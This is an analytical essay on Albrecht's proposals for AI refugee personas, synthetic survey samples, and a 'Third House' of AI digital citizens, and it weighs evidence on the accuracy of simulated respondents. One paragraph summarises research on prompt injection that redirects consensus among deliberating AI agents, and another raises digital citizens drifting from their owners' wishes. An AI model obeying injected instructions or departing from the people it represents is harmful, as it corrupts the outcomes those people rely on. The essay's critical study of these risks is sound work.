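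Amina is a single persona, but researchers more often build a synthetic sample, a set of simulated respondents meant to stand in for a whole population. Albrecht cites encouraging early work on American opinion by Lisa Argyle and colleagues and by Nathan Sanders and colleagues, both from 2023. He also cites Julien Boelaert and colleagues, who found in 2024 that simulated answers varied too little and matched particular social groups badly.

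Later results mostly support Boelaert. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the survey company's first test came within four percentage points of the real result on familiar political questions, but the average error for subgroups was ten points, and for the smallest it could reach 30. Verasight has a commercial interest in surveys of real people, but researchers elsewhere have found the same weakness. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center reported that synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

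The study most relevant to Amina, *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026), asked three leading models to answer as members of particular social groups and compared their answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models were less accurate than a rule that gave every group the survey's average answer. They were least accurate for people with little education, low incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. A refugee in Metche is likely to belong to several such groups, and much less has been written about people like her than about any group in North America.

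Accurate overall results can hide errors about individuals and subgroups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models reproduced the overall results of an American attitude survey and a 63-country values survey reasonably well, but failed to predict individuals and distorted subgroups. Hu, Baumann and colleagues built a benchmark, described in *SimBench* (2026), to standardise such tests. The best score on it is 40.80 out of 100, according to *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026).

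Albrecht could reply that his anthropologist agent supplies the knowledge these models lack. That is plausible for facts such as the size of a food ration, but much less so for opinions that nobody has recorded.

A better test of simulated refugees is now under way. UNHCR (the UN's refugee agency), UNICEF, the World Bank and Stanford University are among the partners in a competition to predict the answers to surveys. The surveys are unpublished, so no model can have memorised the answers. SimulacraBench's *Benchmarking AI's Ability to Augment Development Data* (2026) reports about 40,000 respondents in 14 countries, including about 10,300 in a survey of Syrian refugee households. Entrants submit code, which the organisers run on the hidden data without a network connection, so nobody can send the questions to a commercial chatbot.

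The scoring also corrects the main fault in Amina's test. A model has to give a probability for each possible answer, and its score depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. On the borrowing question, where 58% had said yes, a forecaster who gave "yes" a 58% chance for everyone would lose about 0.68 points per person on average. One who was 99% sure of "yes" for everyone would lose about 1.94, even though both would have matched the most common answer. The organisers set zero on their scale at the crowd's average, so a model earns a positive score only if it can tell people apart.

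### "What would happen if we did not use" them?

Albrecht and his colleagues presented the personas at a UNU workshop on 15 May 2025. UNU's *AI agents in humanitarian action* lists six speakers from humanitarian work, UN bodies, Meta and the US Army War College, and describes none of them as a representative of refugees.

Many participants disliked the idea. Albrecht reports in his blog post that one asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real refugees could tell their own stories. Others said refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life" and worried that the software might make their suffering look milder than it is. Albrecht concluded that personas could make information easier to get while distancing officials from the people it concerns. He responded that personas should complement direct contact, and that spending on governance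 should equal spending on the tools. In the working paper, though, he had accepted that personas could replace older methods in some high-risk situations.

In May, *AI agents in global governance* (Albrecht, 2025) called virtual representation of unheard groups "a promising solution". Albrecht was more cautious when he spoke to the press in July. "We're just playing around with the concept," he said in *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, where he denied that he was proposing the personas as solutions for the UN. He described them as a kind of straw man, built so that people would attack it and expose its weaknesses. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who leads AI research at UNU-CPR, argued that a company would sooner or later deploy such agents in humanitarian work without much principle or thought, so the UN should work through the ethics first. That is a good reason to study personas, but it does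 not require a public website where anyone can chat with a simulated refugee.

In the working paper, his main defence of personas is to ask what an organisation would do without them. He calls this the null hypothesis, although statisticians use that term for the assumption that an effect does not exist. He argues that simulated answers may be better than no data where surveys are impossible. Even where surveys are possible, untrained interpreters distort answers, and people may tell an aid worker whatever seems likely to bring help. Without Abdalla, a mediator would have to rehearse with colleagues who may know little about the RSF.

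But an agency without Amina would still have the documents in her knowledge base. A plain search tool could retrieve the same passages and show the aid worker where each came from, without simulating a refugee. The agency could also telephone people in the camp or ask a refugee-led organisation. Amina's knowledge base is full of surveys and would inherit many of their faults, and Albrecht's own test treats survey results as the truth.

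He is right that the persona should be judged against the realistic alternative, not a perfect survey. It might beat that alternative as a way to test a draft questionnaire, where a confusing question would be easy to fix. It is a much weaker basis for allocating food. MacLennan, Haupt and colleagues warn in *Can AI help us hear communities more clearly and efficiently?* that a confident but wrong simulation "launders a bad guess into an official-looking number".

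SimulacraBench's organisers describe a safer arrangement, in which a model predicts everyone's answers and researchers interview a small random sample to measure its error. If the model predicts that 70% of a camp has borrowed money, but overestimates the share by 12 points among the people interviewed, researchers can correct the estimate to 58%. The number of interviews this saves depends on how well the model predicts individuals, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* found models weak at this. The method also requires some real interviews, so it cannot help in places that nobody can reach, where Albrecht's argument is strongest.

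### Who should approve a persona

Albrecht's five recommendations include that a persona should be able to identify the documents behind an answer and explain its reasoning in terms a user without technical training can follow. Identifying sources is feasible for retrieved passages but, as he concedes, not for what the model absorbed in training. Explaining the reasoning is harder, because a language model can give a convincing explanation that does not match how it arrived at the answer.

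He also recommends starting with pilots and connecting personas to existing forecasting systems, such as UNHCR's Project Jetson, which tried to predict displacement in Somalia. He suggests surveying replicas of people about to flee to find out where they would go. Connecting personas to forecasts seems premature, because errors in the two could compound each other, and officials would have trouble telling which had misled them.

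Albrecht's most important recommendation is that the communities a persona portrays should have real authority over it. Refugee-led organisations from Darfur, for instance, should review and approve Amina. In the working paper, he proposes that such groups have the right to approve, modify or even drive development, and in the blog post he adds the right to reject. The right to reject matters because many workshop participants objected to the whole idea rather than to details of Amina's answers. Albrecht does not report that any refugee organisation reviewed Amina before the persona went online.

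He acknowledges that such a review would take money and training. Someone would also have to decide which organisations could speak for the camp. An organisation that knew enough to correct Amina could also answer many of an aid agency's questions directly. But it could not answer every agency every week, and it might prefer to approve a persona for routine questions and answer the important ones itself.

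The rule is hard to apply to Abdalla because the group he portrays is the RSF, which should not have a veto over how mediators prepare to face it. People who have lived under its control and negotiators who have dealt with its commanders would be better judges.

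## The Third House, a chamber of AI representatives

Ask Amina represented a whole group, and no real woman in Metche instructed the software. In the last chapter of *Political Automation*, Albrecht makes the more ambitious proposal that every citizen have an AI representative and that these representatives meet in a chamber. He calls them "digital citizens" and the chamber the "Third House", because it would be added to the two houses of a legislature such as the US Congress. The chapter is about 17 pages long, but he has returned to the idea in several interviews.

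### From a citizen's preferences to a rule

The Third House would legislate only on the government's own use of AI. Albrecht, talking to Wang, compared a digital citizen to an avatar in a video game such as Roblox. Its owner "drives" it by telling it what is good and what is bad. The digital citizen takes these preferences into a virtual chamber, where it deliberates with millions of others, and together they decide what political machines may do. The existing houses would remain, and the Third House would be an extra layer.

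Suppose a welfare office uses software to flag claims that look fraudulent. Someone has to choose how suspicious a claim must look before the office stops payments. If the threshold is low, the office catches more fraud but also cuts off more honest people. A woman who once lost her benefits by mistake could tell her digital citizen that no payment should stop until an official has read the file. Her neighbour might worry more about fraud. Their digital citizens would put both views to the chamber, which would set a rule for the software.

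In his interviews, Albrecht does not explain who would put questions on the agenda, whether a simple majority would decide them, or what would happen if parliament disagreed. According to the publisher's description of his book, the chamber would rest on direct democracy, unlike the existing houses. But it would be direct only if people decided each vote themselves. If a digital citizen voted on facial recognition based on its owner's views on welfare fraud, its vote would only be a prediction of what the owner would choose.

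### Are elected bodies too slow?

Albrecht argues for a new chamber mainly because representative government is slower than software. Voters have to elect a representative, who then has to deliberate with others, while software makes decisions continuously. He told Wang that "we need to fight fire with fire" because he thinks no rule will prevent AI from nudging people's behaviour. In his view, governments should still regulate AI, but citizens also need AI of their own.

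However, slow institutions already govern very fast systems. US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. Regulators set that rule in advance, so when it stopped the market four times in March 2020, no official had to keep up with a trading program. A legislature can likewise require a human check before a benefit stops, order audits and let courts cancel bad decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme broke social security law that parliament had already passed, so a faster legislature would not have helped much, though an auditor with access to the calculation might have.

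Albrecht's point that no politician can keep track of so many tools is a better argument. But the Third House would have the same problem, since digital citizens cannot set rules for tools that nobody has disclosed. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, his former UNU-CPR colleague and now chief AI officer for New York State, described a more ordinary approach, which needs no new chamber, at an April 2026 panel held by Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. Since 2024, state policy has forbidden agencies to let AI make decisions without human oversight. The task for 2026, which she called "a lot of work", was to turn such principles into questionnaires and model checks, and to find a platform on which every agency could report them.

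The threshold in the welfare example is probably the best case for the Third House. Parliaments rarely vote on such settings, so officials or contractors choose them, and a government may have thousands. Citizens have a good claim to a say in these choices, but a government could ask a random sample of real people instead. A country with 50 million adults could ask 1,000 different people about each of 1,000 settings a year, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The average adult would answer once in 50 years. These surveys would cost money, but they wouldn't require anyone to trust a replica.

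Albrecht expects the change to go much further than AI policy. He told Wang that parliaments may one day become largely ceremonial, like the British and Japanese monarchies, though he was thinking in "cycles of hundreds of years" and expected countries to differ. In the Ralph Bunche Institute interview in mid-2026, he said more bluntly that human representatives will eventually be "out of a job" because they will be too slow and make too many mistakes. This is hard to reconcile with the Third House as an extra layer with one narrow subject, because if AI ends up running most of government, a chamber that legislates on AI in government will legislate on most things.

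The forecast also assumes that people value representatives mainly for speed and accuracy. Voters can question a representative in public and remove one who lets them down. It is unclear how they could do the same with a chamber of several million AI agents whose debates no human could follow.

### How well can a replica represent one person?

The idea of a software delegate is older than Albrecht's book. César Hidalgo, a researcher on collective decision-making, proposed "augmented democracy" in 2018. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) explains in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* that parties offer voters a bundle of policies, so someone who likes a party's health policy has to accept its tax policy too. A personal software agent could learn its owner's preferences and represent them on each policy separately. Hidalgo's idea could apply to any policy, whereas Albrecht limits his chamber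 to governments' use of AI.

Hidalgo has helped test his version. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) describes an experiment in which 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from personal details such as age, education and political orientation. The best model was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In most comparisons, the models were also more accurate than assuming that people always choose their own candidate's policies.

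These models are now old, and newer ones might do better. But they had no data on people's earlier choices, so the test measured only how well a profile predicts choices, and a digital citizen would need more than that. All six models were also more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for graduates than for everyone else.

Such uneven errors could change the result of a vote. Imagine that 55% of citizens support a rule and 45% oppose it. If digital citizens vote correctly for 70% of the supporters and 85% of the opponents, they will be right about 77% of the time overall, the same accuracy as the best model in Brazil. But the rule will get only 45% of the votes (0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.15 ≈ 0.45) and fail. Adding millions more digital citizens with the same bias would not change the result.

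Replicas can do better when they start from what a person has said. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer questioned 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers have since updated the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model.

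| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The same material, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best Claude replica covers about two-thirds of the distance between giving everyone the same answer and matching people's answers as well as they match their own. This is a real achievement, but the replica still gets more than one answer in four wrong. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the widely quoted figure of 85% from the earlier version of the study was a percentage of people's own consistency, not of answers. The same calculation would turn the new 72.8% into 92%, which a careless buyer could easily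 misread as the share of correct answers. In economic games with real money, the extra material did not improve the predictions.

Other tests are less encouraging. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), replicas with rich personal data scored 0.748 for closeness to people's real answers, compared with 0.746 for replicas with only demographic details and 0.629 for random guesses. Choosing the relevant parts of a person's record seems to help. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), this raised a small model's exact matches from 57% to 62% in one round and from 56% to 63% in another.

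*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found in a test using personality questionnaires that low average error can also mislead. A model that guesses near the average will be roughly right about most people and badly wrong about unusual ones, and most of the models tested stayed close to such general expectations. A chamber built on them would be worst at representing the people whose views are hardest to guess, who gain most from speaking for themselves.

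All of this concerns answers to fixed questions. In a debate, a digital citizen would also have to change its position when its owner would, and a questionnaire cannot test that.

### Three dangers and the tether

In the Ralph Bunche Institute interview, Albrecht himself named three dangers. The first is that governments might treat preferences inferred by software as consent. He imagines officials justifying a policy by announcing that they consulted a synthetic sample and it agreed. He asks whether such a sample carries any authority and answers "a hard no". The second danger is that digital citizens deliberate with one another and drift away from what real people want. The third is that people leave politics to their digital citizens and stop thinking about it.

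Albrecht's general answer is the "tether", the link by which real people keep control of the AI systems that represent them and from which the Third House would get its authority. Two rights would support the tether. The first, the right to see one's own data, would make it "conscious", in his word, because people cannot correct a digital version of themselves that they have never seen. The second is freedom of thought. Albrecht argues that free speech once protected democracy because citizens deliberated by speaking. If machines now deliberate using what they infer people think, citizens also need a right to reply "that's not what I'm thinking".

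The tether addresses the first danger if a vote counts only after its owner has approved it. Albrecht does not specify when a digital citizen would have to ask for approval. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a working example from paid online surveys, where a replica answered for a worker only when its confidence was above 75%. This left workers to answer 48.9% of the questions themselves. The replicas' answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, enough to turn a neutral answer into mild support. A citizen facing hundreds of rules a year would probably start approving votes without reading them, and the third danger would then bring back the first.

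Drift is easier to detect because officials could give a random sample of owners the same question and the same arguments, and cancel the vote if the owners reached a different conclusion. Albrecht suggests a looser check, in which representatives of communities are consulted regularly.

Albrecht says less about deliberate manipulation. Gudiño-Rosero used data from a British deliberation experiment to study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to a language model inside ordinary text. These attacks can amplify one opinion, suppress another or redirect a consensus. Their success varied with the balance of opinion and the rhetoric used, and models that reasoned before answering were harder to manipulate. Every digital citizen in the Third House would read strangers' arguments, so an attacker would have many chances.

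Neither right does much about the third danger, and Albrecht admits that regulation would leave it unsolved. He hopes that AI will make people smarter on balance. In 2025 he was more optimistic about handing over the mental work of politics, which he compared to using a tractor instead of ploughing by hand. He told his old university in an interview about the book that this would free people to discuss their values. But people often work out their values by arguing about particular cases, so someone who has never thought about welfare fraud has little to tell a digital citizen about it.

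Albrecht also fears a new class divide between people who can direct AI and people who are subject to its decisions. The Third House could reproduce this divide, because a citizen who corrected her digital citizen every week would be represented more accurately in votes than a neighbour who never checked his.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already protects freedom of thought, and governments may not suspend that right even in an emergency. Albrecht would extend it to what software infers about people. One way to do this would be to require officials to show people any inference about their opinions or emotions before acting on it. This would be valuable even without a Third House. It would also limit how a Third House could be designed, because a digital citizen that used its owner's social media posts to fill gaps in its instructions would be making the kind of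 inference the right is meant to control.

### Dublr.ai and the objections in New York

Albrecht is now trying to build part of the Third House as chief executive of Dublr.ai, which he calls the "first iteration" of its infrastructure. The company makes synthetic samples from academic research, demographic data and polls, and offers them to community organisers, charities, humanitarian agencies and local and state governments. As he describes it, the product simulates groups, so it is closer to Amina than to a digital citizen with one owner. The company is working separately on ways for community representatives to influence the samples.

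When Albrecht argues that governments will inevitably use such tools, he is therefore also describing his own market. His customers are the institutions that make the decisions, and they could use a synthetic sample to make the false claim of consent that he fears. He accepts that a sample can never match people exactly, because people have new ideas. In the interview, he mentions a method for checking accuracy but gives no error rates. Dublr could publish them and write contracts that forbid customers from presenting a simulation as a public consultation.

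*Political Automation* seems to have had no scholarly reviews so far, so some of the few direct objections to its main proposal come from the Carnegie Council panel. "I am not quite sold," said Alexis Crews, a senior fellow at All Tech Is Human, a responsible-technology group. She asked how the system would represent people whose languages AI models barely cover, and whether citizens want governments to use their data in this way.

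Albrecht replied that AI translation can bring people into discussions that now exclude them. That is true of people who take part themselves, but a simulation also needs data on what speakers of a small language think. He also said governments already have too much data and his system would not give them more. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence on replicas. Park and colleagues got their best results from two hours of each person's life story plus a long survey, all of which somebody would have to store.

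An audience member asked about people with no phone or internet access. Albrecht answered that an institution would have to guarantee their inclusion, but that designing it was "not my job". This is a large gap, because he had argued minutes earlier that institutions should come after ethical principles and policies.

Albrecht suggested a "community in the loop", in which each resident would spend about five minutes describing their politics to a shared language model. The model would then make urgent decisions that could not wait for a human. Unlike the Third House, which would set rules for machines, this model would decide cases. Two months later Albrecht insisted that inferred preferences carry no authority, so residents would at least have to vote first on which decisions to hand over.

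### A version for the United Nations

In his May 2025 article for Columbia University, Albrecht applied a version of the idea to international organisations. He argued that they suffer from a "perspective deficit" because their decisions regularly leave out people in war zones, the very young and the very old. AI agents could give such groups an "AI Voice", a term he borrows from the researchers Scheuermann and Aristidou. Ordinary sentiment analysis measures opinions that people have already expressed, whereas an agent could also respond to an untried policy. He quotes researchers at UNU-Macau, another institute of the UN University, who suggest that AI proxies could even represent future generations in climate decisions.

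Albrecht says communities must know about the agents and be able to opt out, and people should own their digital counterparts and be able to adjust them. He wants the agents to add to direct participation without replacing it, because taking part is a right in itself. Opting out is simple for a replica of one person, but when a persona represents a whole refugee camp, it is unclear how many residents must object before it is taken offline. Future generations cannot object, so whoever writes the agents' instructions decides what those generations are assumed to want.

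The UN's members are states, which makes authority harder to establish than in a national Third House. Masalit refugees, for example, have no seat, so someone else would have to admit a persona for them to a debate. That could be Sudan, whose war they fled, Chad, which hosts them, or the UN's refugee agency, and each might approve a different persona. It is also unclear whom the personas' agreements would bind, since most General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations even when states pass them.

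At the Carnegie Council panel, Fournier-Tombs asked Albrecht whether an international version of the Third House would represent countries or large groups of people. He did not choose between them, but said that most experiments were happening in cities, that the UN was also quite innovative, and that the levels of government would link up over years or decades.

The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, already gives votes to people who do not represent governments. Each member state sends four delegates, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate votes separately. Governments have to choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the main employers' and workers' organisations. A treaty created this arrangement, and its delegates are people who answer to organisations with real members.

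A persona could enter the UN much more easily as evidence. Non-governmental organisations with consultative status can already submit written statements to some UN bodies, and they could include a labelled simulation with its sources and known error rates. Diplomats could question or ignore it, and no government could claim that the refugees had agreed.
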